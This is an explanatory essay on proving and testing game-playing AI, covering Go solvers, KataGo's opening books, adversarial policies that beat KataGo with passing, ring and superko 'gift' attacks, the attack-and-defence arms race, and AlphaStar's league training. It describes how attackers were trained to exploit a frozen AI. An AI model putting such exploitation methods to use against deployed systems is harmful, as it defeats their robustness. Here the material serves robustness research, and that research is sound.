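No program has solved ordinary 7×7 Go, but several teams have worked on an easier variant called Killall-Go. Black places two stones on the first turn and must capture every White stone. White wins by keeping any group alive. Many experts believe that White wins 7×7 Killall-Go, but *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) still treats this as unproved.

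*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) proves that White wins after 16 particular three-move openings. The solver uses a neural network that predicts how much work a proof will take. Such networks learn mostly from games in which both sides play well, but a proof must also cover the loser's worst moves, so their estimates are often poor for the positions the solver has to examine. Wu and colleagues therefore kept training the network during the search on the positions the solver was working on. With nine graphics cards, this cut the total time from 284 hours to 67, though it slightly slowed the search on a few of the easiest openings.

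The team published its complete solution trees, so others can inspect the strategies as well as the results. The solver failed to settle some other openings within a day, and the whole game remains unsolved.

Two further techniques reduce the search without making it less rigorous. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) defines a *relevance zone* as a region whose contents are enough to guarantee the win, whatever stones lie outside it. The solver can then ignore moves outside the zone and reuse the proof on any board with the same stones inside it. Lin and colleagues reduced the average zone from 26.5 of the board's 49 points to 22.8 by solving positions repeatedly while forbidding the solver to rely on certain points.

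The other technique concerns seki, which Benson's test does not recognise. Tsai and colleagues checked about three million small patterns by exhaustive search and built a table of the 254,342 that are seki. With this table, the solver took 482 seconds to settle a position it had failed to settle in a day. The gains on two common openings were only 10% and 18%.

### Learned guesses and checked proofs

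Sanko also learns from experience, though with a much simpler model than a neural network. The model uses 14 features, such as the number of stones and liberties on each side, to estimate the probability *p* that the player to move will win. New positions then start with these numbers instead of 1:

proof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln p)

disproof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln(1 − p))

At *p* = 0.9, the proof number is about 8 and the disproof number about 148, so a win should be much easier to prove than a loss. If the model is wrong, the solver spends time on the wrong moves, but it cannot record a false result, because a position counts as proved only when its proof number reaches 0, and the model's guess is always at least 1. Only finished games, certified safe territory and checked earlier proofs can bring the number down to 0.

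On a set of test positions, Sanko needed 4.7 times as many search steps without any such estimates. A bad model could therefore make the solver run out of time and return no answer, but any answer it did return would still be correct. This resembles an arrangement that a commenter on MuZero proposed for AGI, but here the checking part works from exact rules.

The same reasoning allows Sanko to ignore some moves of the player it is trying to prove the winner, such as filling one's own eye. A win proved without those moves is still valid. If the search fails, Sanko reports "unknown", not a loss. For example, on the 1×12 board with a komi of 1.5, Black can win only by filling an eye. The restricted searches for Black and for White both failed, and only a full search found the win.

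### KataGo's opening books are estimates

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. The KataGo project publishes large collections of analysed openings, called books, for boards up to 9×9. To build a book, the program searches a position, adds the move it rates highest, then bans that move and searches again to examine the alternatives. For the 9×9 books it used up to 500,000 visits at a time.

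According to the project's page, even the 7×7 book is not a solution in the mathematical sense, and the 9×9 book is a compilation of a top program's opinions. KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, wrote in *KataGo 7x7 Opening Books* that rigorous solvers are probably still far from being able to solve 7×7. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, lightvector considers 9 points a decent guess for the value of 7×7 under Chinese rules.

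These evaluations change as the analysis grows. According to *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!*, the first 9×9 book reversed KataGo's earlier evaluation that a certain first move was probably optimal. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that some positions deep in the book switched from winning to losing, though the main openings remained stable. The books are not proofs, because a proof has to settle every reply and the books leave most replies unexplored. They may well still be right about most of what they cover, especially on 7×7.

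### From 30 points to 361

Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a board with 30 points has 3³⁰ arrangements, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, including some that the rules do not allow. The full board has 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷².

A solver does not have to examine every arrangement. Sanko's proofs for 5×6 took about 1.6 trillion search steps, less than 1% of the number of arrangements. However, Kharma and Schintke found that on boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three added points. They estimate that 6×6 would take at least 50 days on their machine, while their growth rate suggests between 11 weeks and two years. If the work grew tenfold for every three points all the way to 19×19, the full board would take about 10¹¹⁰ times as much work as 5×6. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but faster computers will not make up for a difference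 of anything like this size.

Complexity theory studies how hard it is to decide, for any position, whether the player to move can force a win, and how that difficulty grows with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved in the 1980s that this problem is EXP-complete for Go without a general ban on repetition, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size.

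With superko, a solver may also have to keep track of an enormous number of earlier boards. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, proved that the problem with superko is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes a logic circuit that recognises which boards have already occurred. This means that, in the worst case, any general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Robson asked more than 40 years ago whether this is also true without the circuit, and the question is still open.

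These theorems rule out a fast test, comparable to Bouton's rule, that decides every position on every size of board. They do not imply that the 19×19 board cannot be solved, because that is a single board with a fixed number of positions. They also concern specially constructed positions, not the empty board. Deciding arbitrary positions in Hex is hard too, yet the short argument about an extra stone settles who wins from the empty board. Nobody knows of a similar argument for Go, but the theorems do not rule one out.

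### What a proof about AlphaGo or KataGo would have to cover

The most obvious theorem would be that the program never loses from the empty 19×19 board. With a komi of 7.5 there are no draws, so the theorem could hold for only one colour, because if two copies of the program play each other, one of them loses. A proof for KataGo playing White would also show that White can always win at that komi, which means that Black's margin before komi is at most 7 points under perfect play. Existing solvers are far from being able to prove such a result for 19×19 Go.

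The proof would have to cover every legal opponent. It would also have to specify one exact program, including its number of visits, any randomness and its rounding, as would a proof about any agent that searches. Under superko, it would have to cover the history of the game as well as the board.

A weaker theorem could cover only some positions. On a very small board, a checker could use the same exhaustive method as for tic-tac-toe, but it would have to run KataGo's full search at each step. The result would apply to only one version of KataGo at one setting.

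Exact solutions may also be possible for late endgames on the full-size 19×19 board, when most of the board is already settled. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used an exact solver for endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the undecided areas into small, separate regions. The solver can handle some puzzles whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller compared KataGo's moves with those of the solver. On 22 difficult puzzles, a strong network with 100 visits chose a correct move 77% of the time. On an easier set, KataGo with 500 visits per move kept its win in 90.8% of games against the solver. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo still preferred a losing move after more than 200,000 visits. Its choices also varied between runs.

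Each measured mistake is also a counterexample to the claim that this version of KataGo, at the settings tested, plays perfectly from every position. That claim is therefore false and cannot be proved. The mistakes do not show whether KataGo could lose from the empty board, although specially trained opponents have beaten some versions from there. Outsiders cannot attempt even the small-board check on AlphaGo, because DeepMind has not released the network. The solver teams prove results about positions and do not claim any theorem about how either program chooses its moves. Wu and colleagues state that learned players, however strong, are not guaranteed to make correct decisions.

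## How Go programs are tested by play, and the weaknesses this missed

The developers of AlphaGo and KataGo judge their programs by their game results. New networks play older ones, and finished programs play rival programs and sometimes professionals.

### Matches against networks, programs and people

In their 2016 paper on AlphaGo, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the program had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

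AlphaGo began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned only from self-play. In each position, tree search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the finished games. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Training can also make a network worse, so each new one had to pass a test before it could generate further games. It played 400 games against the best network so far, with 1,600 visits per move, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A network as strong as the old one would pass about one time in 50. KataGo's original training run used a looser rule that required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong network passes that test slightly more than half the time, so the rule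 mainly rejects networks that have become clearly weaker.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten professionals in 60 online games in a row.

The early evidence of KataGo's strength was less direct. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo beat the programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after a fairly short training period. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. This suggested that KataGo would beat those professionals too.

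*Elo ratings* extend this kind of reasoning to thousands of games. They give each player one number, and the difference *d* between two players' numbers predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win 76% of their games. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. With that lead, Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 of 100.

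The formula treats strength as a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. No set of ratings can describe rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

In July 2026, the ratings on KataGo's training site were based on about two million games. KataGo's developers include a variety of networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but they warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only against each other.

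### What a thousand games can show

Suppose a program plays 1,000 games and loses none. If its true loss rate is *p* and the games are independent, the chance of no losses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the loss rate is below about 0.3%.

The same calculation for other unbeaten runs gives:

| Games without a loss | Loss rate is below |
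|---|---|
| 20, as for ELF OpenGo against professionals | 14% |
| 100, as for AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A larger sample gives a tighter limit, but the limit applies only to opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test. If one opponent in 100,000 uses a strategy that always beats the program, a test of 1,000 games has a 99% chance of missing it. Someone who knows the strategy can use it in every game and always win.

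The games also have to be independent. If two deterministic programs play 1,000 games from the same starting position, every game will be the same, and the last 999 will add no information.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

To find such a strategy, Wang and colleagues built an *adversarial policy*, an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent by finding its weaknesses. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program the public could download, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

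The researchers assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look at its weights. Anyone with a copy of an open-source program has at least this much access. The researchers also assumed KataGo would not change during the attack. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The training resembled KataGo's own self-play, with several changes:

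1. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from the turns on which it was the one to move.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play a program can use its own network for this, because it is its own opponent.
3. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the finished KataGo. It therefore began with an early version of KataGo and moved on to later versions, and then to versions with more search, once it won often enough.

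In most of the experiments, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's network alone, without search. A more exact version ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply, which multiplied the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits.

### The passing trick and the rule that stopped it

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the rest, which KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too.

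Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and award the game to KataGo. But KataGo was trained under computer rules, which count every stone left on the board, so the scattered stones prevented it from scoring points for most of its territory.

This win is weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go, since one more capture would usually have won KataGo the game. But KataGo still lost under the rules it had trained on. The attacker trained for 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's own training, where a GPU-day is one day's work for a single V100, a graphics chip used for AI. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched. With KataGo limited to eight visits per move, the attacker won 15% of the time, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

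Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand that let KataGo pass only if all its remaining legal moves were inside its own permanently safe territory, a concept that builds on Benson's test. Ordinary code enforced the rule, so it held whatever the network's weights were. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against KataGo with this rule.

The rule seems to have made the program slightly weaker. In matches between the two versions, the defended one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. Equally strong players would rarely produce a gap that large by chance, though Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong.

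By the calculation above, 1,000 games without a loss put the defended program's loss rate below 0.3%. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against it to produce a second attacker. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the same network, which again played without search.

### Rings of stones

The second attacker, which did not use the passing trick, let KataGo build a chain of stones in a loop around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo usually had time to save the chain but played elsewhere. The attacker then filled the chain's last liberties and captured the whole ring, which often decided the game.

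Unlike the passing trick, this attack worked when KataGo searched deeply. The attacker itself used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the two lowest figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72% is compatible with a true win rate between about 58% and 84%.

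Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. That is a lot for an individual, but much less than training a stronger Go program would usually take. Human amateurs beat the attacker, so it was not a strong Go program itself.

These results do not fit on a single rating scale. A win rate of 97.3% would put the attacker more than 600 Elo points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. The amateurs who beat the attacker would have to rank higher still, yet KataGo would easily beat them in an ordinary game. Elo ratings rule out this rock-paper-scissors pattern, and many researchers no longer expected it at this level of play. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve.

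People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help on a public Go server. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are placed on the board before the game starts. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

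Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it was set to 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used ring attacks against several more programs.

Outsiders cannot run the same attack on AlphaGo, but a separate team, Timbers and colleagues, trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. AlphaGo may well have had similar weaknesses, but no match against Lee Sedol or Ke Jie could have settled whether it did.

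### Why millions of games did not reveal it

Self-play rewards each side for exploiting the other's mistakes, and idealised forms of it provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real training can miss such weaknesses because it stops long before that point and examines only a tiny share of the possible positions.

In self-play, the same network evaluates the position for both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the side that owns the ring is unlikely to defend it, and the opponent is unlikely to attack it. Rating matches between KataGo networks have much the same limitation, because the networks share their training data and many of their errors.

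In a typical loss to these attacks, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

According to lightvector, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, people first found the weakness around 2020 or 2021, and a check of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo showed the same misjudgements. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness to win games before their work. The error occurred in rare positions, so it had almost no effect on match results until an opponent began to create those positions on purpose.

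lightvector is David Wu, KataGo's main developer. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he suggests why the network makes this error. A useful rule of thumb for judging whether an eye is real looks at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning that its owner will eventually have to fill it. This rule can fail for a chain that loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two eyes look false but still keep the group alive. People usually understand the exception after a few examples, Wu says, whereas a network trained mostly on ordinary groups keeps applying what worked there.

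### Three defences

KataGo's developers began training it against rings in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped working. It won none of 50 games against one of the updated networks playing with 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the updated networks. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now played much better Go because it had 4,096 visits per move. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, the attacker won 17.5% of games, though only 40 were played.

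In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two defences of their own. They attacked all three with essentially the same method as before. The table gives results for attackers trained or retrained against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
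| Prepared positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, network of May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
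| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

**Prepared positions.** The original attacker never beat the defended network of December 2023. After retraining, which used only 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, it won up to 92% of games. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

A separate attacker found a new strategy, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one back, but here that would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal. The attack works less well the more KataGo searches.

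KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost 56% of its games to another ring attacker, even with 65,536 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played attackers in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against, and the final version beat the attackers from all the previous rounds.

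An attacker trained after this version of KataGo won 90% of its games against it at one setting, and 42% when KataGo had 65,536 search visits per move. The attacker's training used 26% as much computation as KataGo's.

A program trained only against attackers from earlier rounds might still be robust to a different kind, so Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It used less than 5% of KataGo's training computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, also by capturing rings. To a person, the differences between these attacks are minor and the new ones are no harder to defend against than the original, but KataGo could not reliably apply what it had learned about one kind of ring to the next.

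KataGo's older networks are convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a player with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate any two parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move. It won two of its three games against professionals.

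A retrained attacker beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so local processing cannot be the whole explanation for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that plays the same way as the program may never expose its errors. They did not test whether a much larger transformer would do better.

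Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may reduce the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a network of this kind on a million human games. On 24 recorded games from the ring attacker, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But that attacker was trained against KataGo, and the arms race suggests that a network's resistance to old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker trained to beat it.

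### What the defences gained

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Training against a known attack took little computation and nearly always worked against that attack. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation to find new attacks as the defending side used to train against them.

Search also gave better protection than before. The original ring attacker first beat KataGo without search, then quickly progressed to beating it at thousands of visits. The separately trained attacker in the arms race stalled after about 1,400 GPU-days, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. With plenty of search, the defended program would usually beat that attacker, but not the final attacker of the nine rounds.

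Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might suffice, and they recommend looking for faster ways to generate them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as the developers of some StarCraft agents have done, or letting the program continue to learn while an attacker probes it. None of these proposals has yet produced a Go program that withstood the same attack method in their tests.

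A system can be expensive to attack without being proven secure. If a successful attack costs at least a million dollars, perhaps nobody would bother to attack a Go program, but that protection could be inadequate for a system that controls money or weapons.

### KataGo in 2026

By July 2026, volunteers had contributed about 95 million self-play games to KataGo's public training run, which began in 2020. The strongest confidently rated network at that point was a large one released in April. On 29 July, KataGo's developers added official support for transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They included the first transformers in the public training run in August.

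The attacks by Wang and Tseng and their colleagues predate these networks, so their win rates cannot be carried over. Neither greater strength in ordinary games nor the change to transformers is a reason to assume that the weakness has gone. In the Go Magic interview, which seems to be older than the new networks, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly. He still regards the underlying problem as unsolved, because rings can combine with shared liberties, eyes of different sizes and kos in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of every combination.

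In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which is worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones.

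Other conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Press accounts say he simplified the board early and protected his lead, and do not describe him capturing rings.

Three games are too few to show how often Shin would win, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Shin said he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo at this handicap. The result suggests that people had overestimated the gap in strength, which is easy to do when a program's ratings come almost entirely from games against related programs.

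### What a loss proves

A loss shows that a program is exploitable only if the program could have won from the starting position. With two extra stones on the board, Black almost certainly wins with perfect play, so KataGo could have lost both games to Shin without making a mistake. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and still won, so KataGo almost certainly lost a game it could have won.

On the empty board, a komi that rules out draws means that one colour can force a win, though nobody has proved which. Suppose KataGo has that colour. Its opponent's result under perfect play is then −1, and the most that any opponent could gain is 2, by winning every game. The ring attacker won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. If it played each colour equally often, it must have won at least 94.6% with either one, since even a perfect record with one colour would leave that much for the other. In terms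 of the earlier definition:

exploitability ≥ (0.946 − 0.054) − (−1) = 1.892

Apart from sampling error, KataGo's score at that setting was therefore close to 2, the worst possible, even though the program was far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

This bound can only rise, because a better attacker would increase it and an attacker that fails leaves it unchanged. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. That could mean that the defended program was hard to exploit, or that the training missed a strategy that wins every time. The final attacker of the nine rounds did far better at 65,536 visits, which shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. Nobody has proved an upper bound below 2 for KataGo on the full board.

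## How StarCraft agents are tested by play

One proposed remedy for KataGo's weakness is to train it against a varied population of opponents. DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar, its agent for the video game StarCraft II, this way on a large scale. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained and tested it.

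### What StarCraft adds to the difficulty

Before the game starts, each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Each player begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game.

Players see enemy units only when their own units are near enough, so they must send out scouts and remember what the scouts found. AlphaStar's network therefore keeps a memory from step to step, and a proof about the network would have to include that memory.

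Hidden information also means that even a perfect StarCraft player may lose some games, because the player may have to choose between strategies at random so that the opponent cannot prepare for them. In Go, by contrast, one colour can always win with perfect play if the komi rules out draws.

The game also runs in real time, with a step every 45 milliseconds and about 15,000 steps in an average game. Each time AlphaStar acts, it chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. It has about 10²⁶ possible choices, compared with at most 362 for a Go player. AlphaStar does not search ahead, which removes one obstacle to a proof, but the proof would still have to cover thousands of actions in a game.

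StarCraft's rules are exact because a program computes them, but the game's publisher, Blizzard, has not released the program's source code. Blizzard also adjusts the rules in updates and changes the maps in use, so a theorem would apply only to particular versions and maps.

Finally, strategies can beat each other in cycles. For example, an early attack may beat spending everything on economic growth, which may beat building heavy defences, which may beat the early attack. An agent that trains only against the latest version of itself can go round such a cycle without improving. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million three-player cycles among the players that AlphaStar's training produced, where each player won at least 70% of its games against the next.

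### Inside AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate good human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games. Three main agents (one for each race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters then started from these networks and improved by playing. Now and then the training program froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league, the pool of possible opponents. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

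| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies when it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
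| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | One time in four |

Main agents and league exploiters don't choose evenly among past players. If *w* is an agent's win rate against an opponent, the usual rule gives that opponent this weight:

weight = (1 − w)ᵖ

The agent then meets each opponent with a probability proportional to its weight, and a larger *p* gives more of the games to the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* is 1 and the agent beats three past players in 100%, 80% and 50% of games. It will never play the first, and will play the second in 29% of its games and the third in 71%. Choosing opponents evenly would waste a third of the games on a player the agent always beats.

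An agent also learns little from repeatedly playing much stronger opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the weight w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about their own strength. A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents spends about half its time playing older copies of them, chosen using this weight.

A main exploiter is an adversarial policy, like the attackers that beat KataGo, but it plays against the agent during training. DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a player's flaws instead of learning to beat everyone. Resetting the exploiters encourages them to find different flaws.

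The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In a simplified test on one map with only Protoss players, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The same tests show how a rating can hide a weakness. An agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played past opponents. But it had forgotten how to beat strategies it could once beat. Its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other training methods.

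### Matches against professionals and anonymous games

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar played five games each against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind presented the games in January 2019. All ten were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and Wünsch, who later co-authored the AlphaStar paper, did not usually play Protoss. This version could act faster than later ones and did not have to move a camera to see different parts of the map. A prototype that had to use the camera then lost a live game to Komincz.

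If one agent had played all ten games, and the games were independent, ten wins would put its loss rate below about 26% with 95% confidence. The wins don't measure performance in games with the other races or maps.

In later, stricter tests, AlphaStar had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which assigned its opponents and one of four maps. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which games were against AlphaStar.

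| Race | Games by imitation network | Games after 27 days of league training | Games by final version | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 30 | 60 | 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 30 | 60 | 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 30 | 60 | 30 | 5,835 |

These ratings put the final version above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. But by Blizzard's formula, 30 games against evenly matched opponents determine a rating only to within about 250 points either way, so the gap between the Terran and Zerg ratings could be chance.

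Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. A player who doesn't know the opponent is AlphaStar cannot study its habits or practise against them.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that the published recordings show top-ranked players easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One is the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. The researchers think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted effectively.

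DeepMind had tested for this kind of weakness. It trained 17 opponents to follow particular strategies, including a cannon rush, and kept them out of the league. The main agents got better against these opponents during training. But doing well against one agent's cannon rush evidently did not guarantee that AlphaStar could stop an expert's.

To prove that AlphaStar was exploitable, an opponent would have to win clearly more than half of a long series against it, with both players using the same race on a fair map. Under those conditions, perfect play gives each side half the wins. A few losses are not enough, because even a perfect player can lose to a gamble. DeepMind has not released the final network, so outsiders cannot play such a series or train an attacker against it.

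### A robustness score from seven opponents

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, propose a cheaper test for agents that learn only from recorded human games. Each agent plays seven fixed opponents: six of the team's own agents and the strongest of the game's built-in programs that obeys the normal rules. One of the resulting measures is a robustness score, which the paper prints as:

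robustness(p) = 1 − min over q in Q of f(p, q)

Here *Q* is the set of opponents and f(p, q) is the chance that player *p* beats opponent *q*, averaged over races and maps.

The formula contradicts the text beside it, which describes a score to be maximised. By the formula, a player who always won would score 0. The published results show which is right. The built-in program beats a copy of itself half the time, so its lowest win rate is at most 50%, and the formula would give it at least 50%. Its published score is 3%. The scores make sense only if robustness is the lowest win rate itself:

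robustness(p) = min over q in Q of f(p, q)

The printed version is close to the win rate of the most successful opponent in the set, a measure of exploitability. It probably contains one subtraction from 1 too many.

With the corrected formula, the best of the six agents scores 50%. It cannot score higher, because it is one of the seven opponents and cannot beat a copy of itself more than half the time. This agent uses tree search with a learned model of the game, and the same kind of agent without search scores 30%. The final AlphaStar scores 100%.

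That 100% does not mean that AlphaStar is unbeatable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Count a draw as half a win, and compare a player who always chooses rock with one who chooses at random:

| Opponents in the set | Score of "always rock" | Score of random player |
|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | 100% | 50% |
| Always scissors, always rock | 50% | 50% |
| Always scissors, always rock, always paper | 0% | 50% |

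Adding an opponent to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it. A low score therefore proves that a player is not robust, but a high score may only mean that the set lacks an opponent who could beat that player. For example, if the only opponent always plays scissors, a player who always plays rock scores better than an unexploitable player, even though it would lose every game to paper. Mathieu and colleagues note that an unexploitable strategy would get the best score if the set contained every possible strategy, but nobody can play games against all of them.

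The averaging can also hide weaknesses. An agent that lost every game in one of the nine race pairings and won every game in the other eight would still have a win rate of 89% against that opponent.

AlphaStar's own record illustrates the gap. By Huang and colleagues' count, it lost 3 of 14 games against amateurs when both sides played Protoss.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league and saw the same decline, but thought the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses that were still there, perhaps because an exploiter that explores freely is unlikely to find a winning plan against a very strong agent.

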